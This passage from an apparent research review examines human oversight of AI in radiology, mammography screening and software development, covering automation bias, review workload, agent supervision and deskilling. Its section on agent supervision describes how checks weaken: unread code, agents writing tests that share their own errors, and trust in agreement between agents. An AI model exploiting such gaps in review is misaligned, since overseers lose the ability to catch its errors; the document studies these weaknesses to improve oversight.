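A simpler form of forcing is a message that asks the user to reflect before accepting an answer. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that this assumes people know when a question is outside their expertise. A radiologist asked to comment on a drug interaction may feel competent because the vocabulary is familiar, so a prompt to think again will only lead her to confirm what she already believes. They propose that the system keep a profile of the user's expertise and intervene more outside those fields.

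When given the profile of someone trained in computing, the system intervened on 3 per cent of computing questions and on all the medical and legal ones. When given the profile of a literature specialist, it intervened on every computing question. This shows that the mechanism can respond to a profile. No human took part, so it is unknown whether the interventions would improve anyone's decisions. Users who overrate their own knowledge could also overstate it in their profiles.

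*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. By that standard, an arrow to the one slice of a scan where blood is visible is useful, because the radiologist can look at that slice in seconds. A paragraph about the typical signs of a haemorrhage doesn't help the radiologist check the answer, because the same text could accompany a scan with no blood.

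*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which 101 US radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups and each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors.

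Their figures on wrong diagnoses do not support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 30 per cent of the cases the model got wrong. Those who saw only a diagnosis did so in 25 to 31 per cent, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the ranked list, which resembles the way physicians reason, did so in 63 to 80 per cent. The comparison is rough, because some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided and the model erred on different cases in different formats.

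Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of the cases when asked to reason step by step, against 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning format still had an advantage after adjusting for whether the model was right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit, but this left fewer cases and excluded those where help made the most difference. The experiment is fair evidence that step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy, but it provides little evidence that such reasoning helps people catch errors.

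Displays of uncertainty are meant to show people which of the machine's answers to check most carefully. They work only if the machine's stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, confidence scores did not identify the items on which people should overrule the model. Chanda and colleagues suspect that confidence scores, like citations, can encourage people to rely on the machine whether or not they are informative.

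A warning can instead come from outside the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in the use of AI. They worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived both of these by averaging the judgements of three models from different families. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

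The warning has the most direct support of the remedies here, because the trial planted errors in the advice and assigned the warning at random. The trial tested the warning's two parts together, so either one might have produced the effect. It also had no group that received error-free advice, so there is no way to tell how much of the damage the warning prevented.

The larger doubt is that three other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher planted in a recommendation but miss one that ChatGPT made itself, if they tend to make the same mistake. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, when the physician most needs a warning.

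### Giving the person and the machine different cases

All of these remedies have the person and the machine judge the same case, and try to improve how the person weighs the machine's answer. A more radical remedy is to divide the work clearly between them, so that the person no longer has to weigh that answer. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have argued for this in radiology, calling it role separation. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, including Rajpurkar, came to a similar view through experiments in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. If people neither follow good advice often enough nor resist bad advice reliably, a hospital may do better by sending each case to either the person or the machine, depending on which handles that kind of case well.

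Breast screening is a natural place to try human-machine collaboration. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists and a workload of hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

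The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover two years of follow-up. The table's figures come from *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that sets out all three analyses of the trial. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds, after the first round found nothing.

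| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51). The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not worse on this measure, and it did. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that it was too small to show that the method was better. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against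 48).

The extra cancers found in the AI group call for some caution. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Many of the extra cancers therefore would not have come to light within two years. Some will be dangerous tumours caught early, but others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused the woman any trouble. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

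According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of the mammograms went to a single reader. If the rest were read twice, every 100 women would need about 110 readings (90 + 20) instead of the 200 needed for double reading, which reduces the workload by about 45 per cent.

MASAI is only a partial test of role separation. The AI sorted the cases and, for most women, replaced the second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the AI's marks while reading. Radiologists were therefore as exposed to automation bias as any other reviewer. The trial compared the whole arrangement with the old one, so it cannot show whether the gain came from how the cases were divided or from the marks.

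*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not know the AI's result and a mammogram with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone was also no worse than two radiologists, within the trial's margin (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04). Because neither the radiologists nor the AI saw the other's answer first, their agreement is more informative than agreement in MASAI.

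### What goes unchecked

When the machine's score determines who reads a case, its worst errors receive the least attention. A cancer that the software gives a low score of 3 goes to one reader, who may be able to tell that the software rated it low-risk. Under double reading, a second radiologist who didn't know the score might catch it.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of screening mammograms, indicates how many cancers this affects. An older version of the model, with the same version number as MASAI's software, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9 per cent would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. If no person read mammograms with lower scores, screening would miss those cancers. With a newer version, the share fell to 6.5 per cent. Neither version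 gave the top score to more than 45 per cent of the mammograms of women who later developed an interval cancer, so most of the tumours that double reading already misses would not be sent to a second reader under this rule.

Some systems already work without anyone checking their output. Sánchez describes a trial in which autonomous software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and no specialist checked the images at the point of care. The software detected 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease, and no one was in a position to catch the cases it missed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight by handover, in which a person takes over at the limits of the machine's competence, from oversight by error detection, in which a person recognises a wrong output and overrides it. Handover is still possible if the software refers doubtful cases to a specialist,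 but error detection is lost for every case that the software clears with confidence.

A clinic can recover some oversight of the cases its software clears by having a specialist read a random sample of them, but when errors are rare the sample has to be large. Suppose the software misses one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms it clears. A sample of 1,000 then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no missed cancer. To be 95 per cent sure of including at least one, the clinic has to sample about 3,000, and the specialist still has to recognise the cancer. Checking whether the miss rate has doubled since last year would take a much larger sample.

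Keeping a person on every case doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice such a change either. Sánchez also discusses a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed its decline in accuracy. A programme that gives up readings therefore needs someone to follow outcomes across all patients, as the MASAI researchers did with interval cancers. They had to wait two years for the results, which came too late to affect the diagnosis of the women who developed those cancers.

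## What joint work costs in time and attention

Most ways of catching a machine's errors take time. A radiologist who forms her own view before opening the software's result has to read the whole scan herself. Hospitals and firms usually adopt such systems to save time, so careful checking works against that goal.

### A time budget

Working with a machine saves a person time only if

*S* + *W* + *C* + *r* × *R* < *A*

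*S* is the time she needs to specify the task, *W* the time she waits with nothing else to do, and *C* the time she needs to check the result. *R* is the time it takes to repair a failure, and *r* is the share of results that fail. *A* is the time the task would take her alone.

The table applies this to two parts of the work on a head scan. The figures are invented, but 8.5 minutes is close to the average Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite for reading a scan without pathology.

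| Minutes | Measuring the volume of a bleed | Making sure that a scan shows no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check | 1 | 7.5 |
| Repair, in 10% of cases | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Total with the machine | 3 | 9 |
| Alone | 10 | 8.5 |

To measure a bleed by hand, a radiologist has to trace the blood on every slice of the scan, but she can see within a minute whether the software's outline follows it. The software saves her little time when it finds no bleed, because to confirm that, she still has to look through all the slices for something it may have missed.

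If the software never failed, the first task would take 2 minutes and the second would take 8.5 minutes, the same as the second takes when she works alone. Higher accuracy therefore saves no time on the second task unless she checks less, so a hospital that expects the software to speed up that task is in effect expecting her to skip some of the checking.

Repairs can take longer than the table suggests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents, which are programs that plan and carry out coding tasks by themselves. When an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts of it. If each attempt fails with probability *r* and each failure requires another full round, the expected time is (*S* + *W* + *C*) /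 (1 − *r*). Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes on instructions, 5 waiting and 20 reviewing in each round, and could do the task alone in 45 minutes. The agent saves time on average only if fewer than one in three attempts fail. If half fail, the task takes an average of an hour.

She also has to decide whether to use the agent before she knows these numbers. The developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they could not always predict how much guidance an agent would need, or when guiding it would take more effort than it saved.

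### How many machines one person can serve

Waiting costs nothing if the person can use the time for something else, such as looking after another machine. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure of this for robots, called fan-out. If a machine can work unattended for a time *N* and then needs the person for a time *I*, she can serve at most

(*N* + *I*) / *I*

machines of that kind. A supervisor whose machines each run for 30 minutes and then need her for 5 can serve seven. In joint work, the software might answer within half a minute and the radiologist might need a minute to look at the answer and reply. Her fan-out is 1.5, which in practice means one, because she can't do anything useful with another patient's scan in half a minute.

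Seven is an upper limit for the supervisor too, because her machines will sometimes need attention at the same time, and she has to recall what each one was doing when she returns to it. If recalling takes her 3 minutes, *I* rises from 5 to 8 minutes and the fan-out drops below five.

Fan-out measures how many machines an operator can keep busy, not how well she checks them. If she replaces each five-minute check with a one-minute glance, her fan-out rises from 7 to 31. A manager who looked only at this number would mistake her neglect for a gain in efficiency.

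For the same reason, longer runs do not automatically let a person look after more agents. Suppose an agent works for an hour and produces a code change that takes her 40 minutes to review properly. The fan-out is (60 + 40) / 40, or 2.5. If a two-hour run produces twice as much to review, the fan-out is still 2.5. It rises only if review time grows more slowly than the output, or if she reviews less of the output.

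### What trials with developers found

The best evidence on how much time and attention joint work takes comes from software development, because researchers can randomise real tasks and the tools keep detailed records. The early trials produced conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval.

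In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

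The recorded times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which is the estimate most productivity surveys collect. The trial therefore does not show that people can't keep track of their hours.

The time budget suggests why these developers lost time. They could work quickly alone because they knew the code well, while their projects' strict standards made checking slow. This explanation is an inference, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to other settings or later models.

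AI's effect on developers' speed has changed with later models, but nobody knows by how much. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original group 18 per cent less time (95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new group 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR calls these data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour.

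Fan-out, where one person serves several machines, also makes the time per task hard to measure. Developers who used agents often did unrelated work while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long either task had taken. In such cases, researchers have to measure what a person gets done in a week or a month.

### Who does the checking

These trials timed the person who wrote the code. In most firms a colleague then reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. Saving the author time can create extra work for the reviewer.

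*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. A more cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and removing changes that affected everyone. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

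The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because there were also more developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If all these figures have the same starting point, there were now 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. Humans reviewed more than twice as many as before, 211 compared with 89, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

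Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fairly fixed amount of close attention and approved the rest without it. The records cannot prove this, because a reviewer may read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment.

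He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company did not revert a larger share of its code changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures are coarse and would miss security holes, slow decay of the code, or faults nobody has noticed yet.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at another company how they experienced the same shift. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The table compares the survey answers with the records from the first company. Respondents not counted in the right-hand column saw no change or were neutral.

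| | Measured at the mid-sized company | Reported by developers at the large company |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3.1 times as many pull requests, 1.5 times as many reviewers | Keeping up has become harder for 56%, easier for 22% |
| Size | Median change grew from 35 to 61 lines | 60% see oversized changes more often, 13% less often |
| Depth | Share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% | 47% more often review less thoroughly than they want to, 19% less often |
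| Pace | From the first human review to merging, changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer | 42% more often feel pressure to review faster, 13% less often |
| Strain | Activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11% | 56% feel more drained by review than before, 24% do not |

The two columns agree on volume, size and depth, which makes those findings more credible. The evidence for fatigue comes only from self-reports, since working late can have other causes. METR (2026), describing its own survey on AI use, calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Whether review has become more draining is an easier question than how many hours AI saves. However, only about 9 per cent of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more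 likely to respond.

Interviews can also give an exaggerated picture. Newman and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees from the people with the heaviest review loads. Several interviewees complained that authors merely passed comments on to an agent, which then failed to act on them properly. In the wider survey, people who said authors now ignored their comments less often outnumbered those who said authors ignored them more often.

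Review takes more effort partly because reviewers can't always tell how much of the code its author has read. They used to read a trusted colleague's code quickly and a beginner's slowly, but one interviewee said he now had to treat every change as if an intern had written it. In the survey, 49 per cent of respondents said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26 per cent said it had become less common.

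Most respondents believed that using AI to review made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not. Perhaps heavy review loads lead people to use it. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to go through an AI review and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to review the change. This returns work to the author, who worked with the agent and knows what the change is for. The colleague's review is still necessary because the author may share the agent's mistake.

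### Oversight as a daily job

Attention can run out even when the work takes few hours. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who had to give feedback on at least five of a chat assistant's conversations each week. The tutors found the load manageable, but one reached the point of no longer wanting to read the conversations. Another said the problem was that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", not the time itself. He had become a tutor to help students, and he did not see how the feedback helped them.

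Practice did not make the work more satisfying. In the first weeks the tutors' sense of mastery mostly did not grow, and some felt less competent than at the start. Seven of the eight felt more mastery after the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Several things changed at once and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show which change helped. Eight people are also too few for statistical analysis. Still, this is one of the few studies to follow overseers for months, and it suggests that an employer who plans only for the time the work takes will underestimate its demands.

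A human partner is less likely to experience this kind of boredom, but she has to concentrate continuously. None of these studies compared fatigue after a day of joint work with fatigue after a day of review, so it is unclear which role a person can sustain for longer.

### How joint work turns into supervision

As agents become able to work alone for longer, staying with them takes more of a person's time. A developer who stays with an agent through a six-hour task gives up six hours of other work, while one who gives instructions, leaves and returns to look at the result gives up perhaps one. Longer tasks therefore give developers more reason to leave, even if they would catch more errors by staying.

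The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had already moved in this direction by the summer of 2025. They worked jointly with the agent mostly in planning, before it started. They drafted plans with it, argued about the design, divided large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the core of the code themselves. After that, they only supervised and reviewed. They rarely watched the agent work, and the few who looked at its log only skimmed it. They reviewed the result at the end.

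Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that it was reasonable not to watch small tasks because each finished quickly and was easy to check. Long tasks lack this safeguard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out runs that failed, whether despite human help or for lack of it.

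Even a fairly reliable agent would often need help over such a stretch. If it has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong in any hour, it will go wrong in 57 per cent of eight-hour runs (1 − 0.9⁸). The person therefore has to stay available, but has little to do for most of the day, which brings back the out-of-the-loop problem. Correcting an agent midway may not work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent did not recover when he redirected it, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting six hours into a run would waste hours of work.

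When the output is too large to read, people look for something smaller that can stand in for it. The developers used four such shortcuts:

- they judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they glanced over summaries and file lists for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent in fields they did not know, and one took agreement between two agents as a further reason for confidence.

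Tests are the best of these shortcuts if a person has decided what they should cover. They take little time to run, and one developer argued that with complete tests nobody would need to read the code. But if the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. Agreement between two agents doesn't help if both make the same mistake. Trusting the agent in fields the person doesn't know is the riskiest shortcut, because it removes the check where the person is least able to notice an error later.

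Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most were heavy users with ample resources, so their habits may not be typical. Even so, those habits show that people who understand the technology well and want to check it still settle for checks that are good enough.

### Where to spend a fixed amount of checking

If a person can't check everything the machine does, the choice of what to check depends on whether the aim is to learn how often the machine is wrong or to stop its errors.

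Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, deal with the first aim. A firm uses AI predictions for many kinds of task and can pay for a limited number of human judgements to correct them. To keep the total error of its estimates as small as possible, it should give each kind of task a number of human judgements proportional to

√(*w* × *A* / *c*)

Here *w* is the importance of the task and *c* is the cost of one judgement. *A*, which stood for time in the earlier budget, is now the variance left in the human judgements after the firm has made the best use of the AI's prediction.

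Suppose an agent introduces a fault into 2 per cent of its changes to payment code and 20 per cent of its changes to the display, and a reviewer has time for 100 checks. If nothing predicts which changes are faulty, *A* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fault rate. This gives 0.0196 for payments and 0.16 for the display, with square roots of 0.14 and 0.40. If both kinds of change are equally important and take equally long to check, she should divide her checks in proportion to these square roots, with 26 for payments and 74 for the display.

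To prevent harm, she should instead start with the changes where a minute of checking prevents the most damage. That depends on how likely a fault is, how much damage it would do, how likely she is to find it and how long the check takes. Suppose a display fault does 1 unit of damage and a payment fault does 100, and she is equally good at spotting both. On average, a hundred payment changes contain 2 faults, which would do 200 units of damage, while a hundred display changes contain 20 faults, which would do 20. Each check of payment code prevents ten times as much damage, so she should read all the payment changes first, even though the agent makes far fewer mistakes there.

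To apply this rule, she needs to know the fault rates, which she learns by checking. If she never opens a display change, she won't notice when the agent gets worse at them. The method of Ye and colleagues handles a similar problem by learning during the work. It assigns the next human judgement to the kind of task where one more might improve the estimates most for its cost, and it favours tasks about which little is known so far. In a simulation, it matched the accuracy of an even spread with up to 22.7 per cent fewer human judgements. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5 per cent. Careful allocation helps most when tasks differ a lot in difficulty, importance and cost, but it can't make up for a serious shortage of reviewers.

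A reviewer who can make 100 checks might therefore use 80 or 90 on the items where the possible damage is greatest and the rest on a random sample of the others. The exact split is a matter of judgement.

When people choose what to check, they may go by interest or ease rather than risk. The tutors liked a new filter because it let them pick the conversations they found most stimulating. In the earlier grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some participants preferred to check the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This kept them motivated, but an interesting conversation is not necessarily a risky one, and people can learn little about the machine's overall error rate from a sample chosen for interest. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and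 keep track of the code that humans no longer read.

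## What the human partner must know, and how skill is lost or kept

However a firm allocates its checks, the person checking must be able to recognise mistakes. This takes three kinds of competence, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

The human partner may be able to do the task unaided, as when a radiologist finds blood on a head scan with the software switched off. She may know where this particular machine fails, for instance that it tends to mistake distortions caused by bone for blood. She may also be good at working with the machine, which means specifying what it should do, questioning its results and taking over when necessary. A person can have one of these skills without the others. An excellent radiologist may never have seen the software, and someone who writes good instructions for a coding agent may be unable to read the code.

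| | Review | Supervision | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task unaided | Enough to judge an output | Enough to take over the whole task, perhaps at short notice | Enough to do her own part and judge the machine's |
| Knowing where the machine fails | Tells her which outputs to examine closely | Tells her when to expect trouble | Tells her which parts to keep for herself |
| Working with the machine | Matters little beyond reading its output correctly | Matters when she sets goals and when she takes over | Matters at every exchange |

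A reviewer needs less unaided skill when checking the software's work is much easier than doing it, as when the software has outlined a bleed on a scan. She needs more when the software reports no blood, because she has to search the scan herself to check. A supervisor rarely has to use her unaided skill, but she needs all of it in an emergency.

Knowledge of a machine's failures goes out of date. A radiologist who had learned which tumours the older mammography model underrated would have had to learn again with the newer one. She would also have needed the skill to read mammograms unaided, because without it she could not recognise a new kind of error.

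### Bainbridge's irony

People keep their unaided skill by practising, and they lose that practice when a machine does the work. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants where operators take over when the automatic controls fail. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so operators who have only watched the automatic controls for a long time may have become inexperienced again. When these operators take over, they cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustments. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

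Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so a classroom course cannot replace practice. Frequent alarms at least keep a plant's operators in practice. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

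Bainbridge saw a similar danger in joint work where a computer advises an operator, even though the operator never stops working. Someone who follows advice reacts more slowly than someone who works out the steps himself, and he gets no practice in thinking for himself. She also wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that he never had to think about it.

Whether a partner stays in practice therefore depends on which parts of the task she still does. In the invented exchange about the Moscow patient's scan, the radiologist still interprets spots, relates them to his fall and writes the report, but the system searches the slices. After a year she may judge marked spots as well as ever but be worse at finding unmarked ones, which she must do to catch the software's omissions. Joint work probably slows the overall loss of skill, but it may not preserve her skill at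 the parts she hands over.

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from how skill and memory work, and did not measure how fast either declines in operators. Recent experiments on collaboration rarely measure this decline. Vaccaro and colleagues write that their estimates from 420 papers do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does it or helps with it. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

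*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using software to mark suspected growths at the end of 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

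All the centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they mostly inspect the bowel. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

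The detailed results do not clearly show that AI was the cause either. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for cancer, stayed the same. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been high to begin with. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

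After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI made up for only part of the skill doctors had lost by using it. They add that randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill. The figures would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

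Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they have done for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over such a period. They use this argument to rule out other trends over time, but it applies equally to deskilling. They instead attribute the drop to doctors who rely on AI becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and also suspected overreliance. If this is right, the doctors were looking less carefully, and more practice might not help.

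Deskilling in colonoscopy is plausible but unproven. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the effect. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and called it an early signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the evidence as inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. That trial is probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that measured how often doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres.

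### Six ways of learning with an assistant

Testing whether people acquire a new skill is easier than testing whether they lose an old one, because the test can take an afternoon. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, to learn it with or without a chat assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, though the assistant in the study ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

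The quiz tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the library's concepts, because someone who checks an AI's code needs these abilities. It did not test code writing, which Shen and Tamkin expect to matter less as AI tools spread.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, which would make the gap 17 points. People with AI were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI did not. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

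They also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
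| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as those who had worked without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent.

The four people in the last row went back and forth with the assistant between 5 and 15 times, but they took the longest and learned the least because they let it solve the problems. Frequent exchange does not seem to preserve learning if the machine does the reasoning.

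This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, which may have encouraged participants to hand over the work. The quiz followed immediately, so it did not measure what they would remember a month later.

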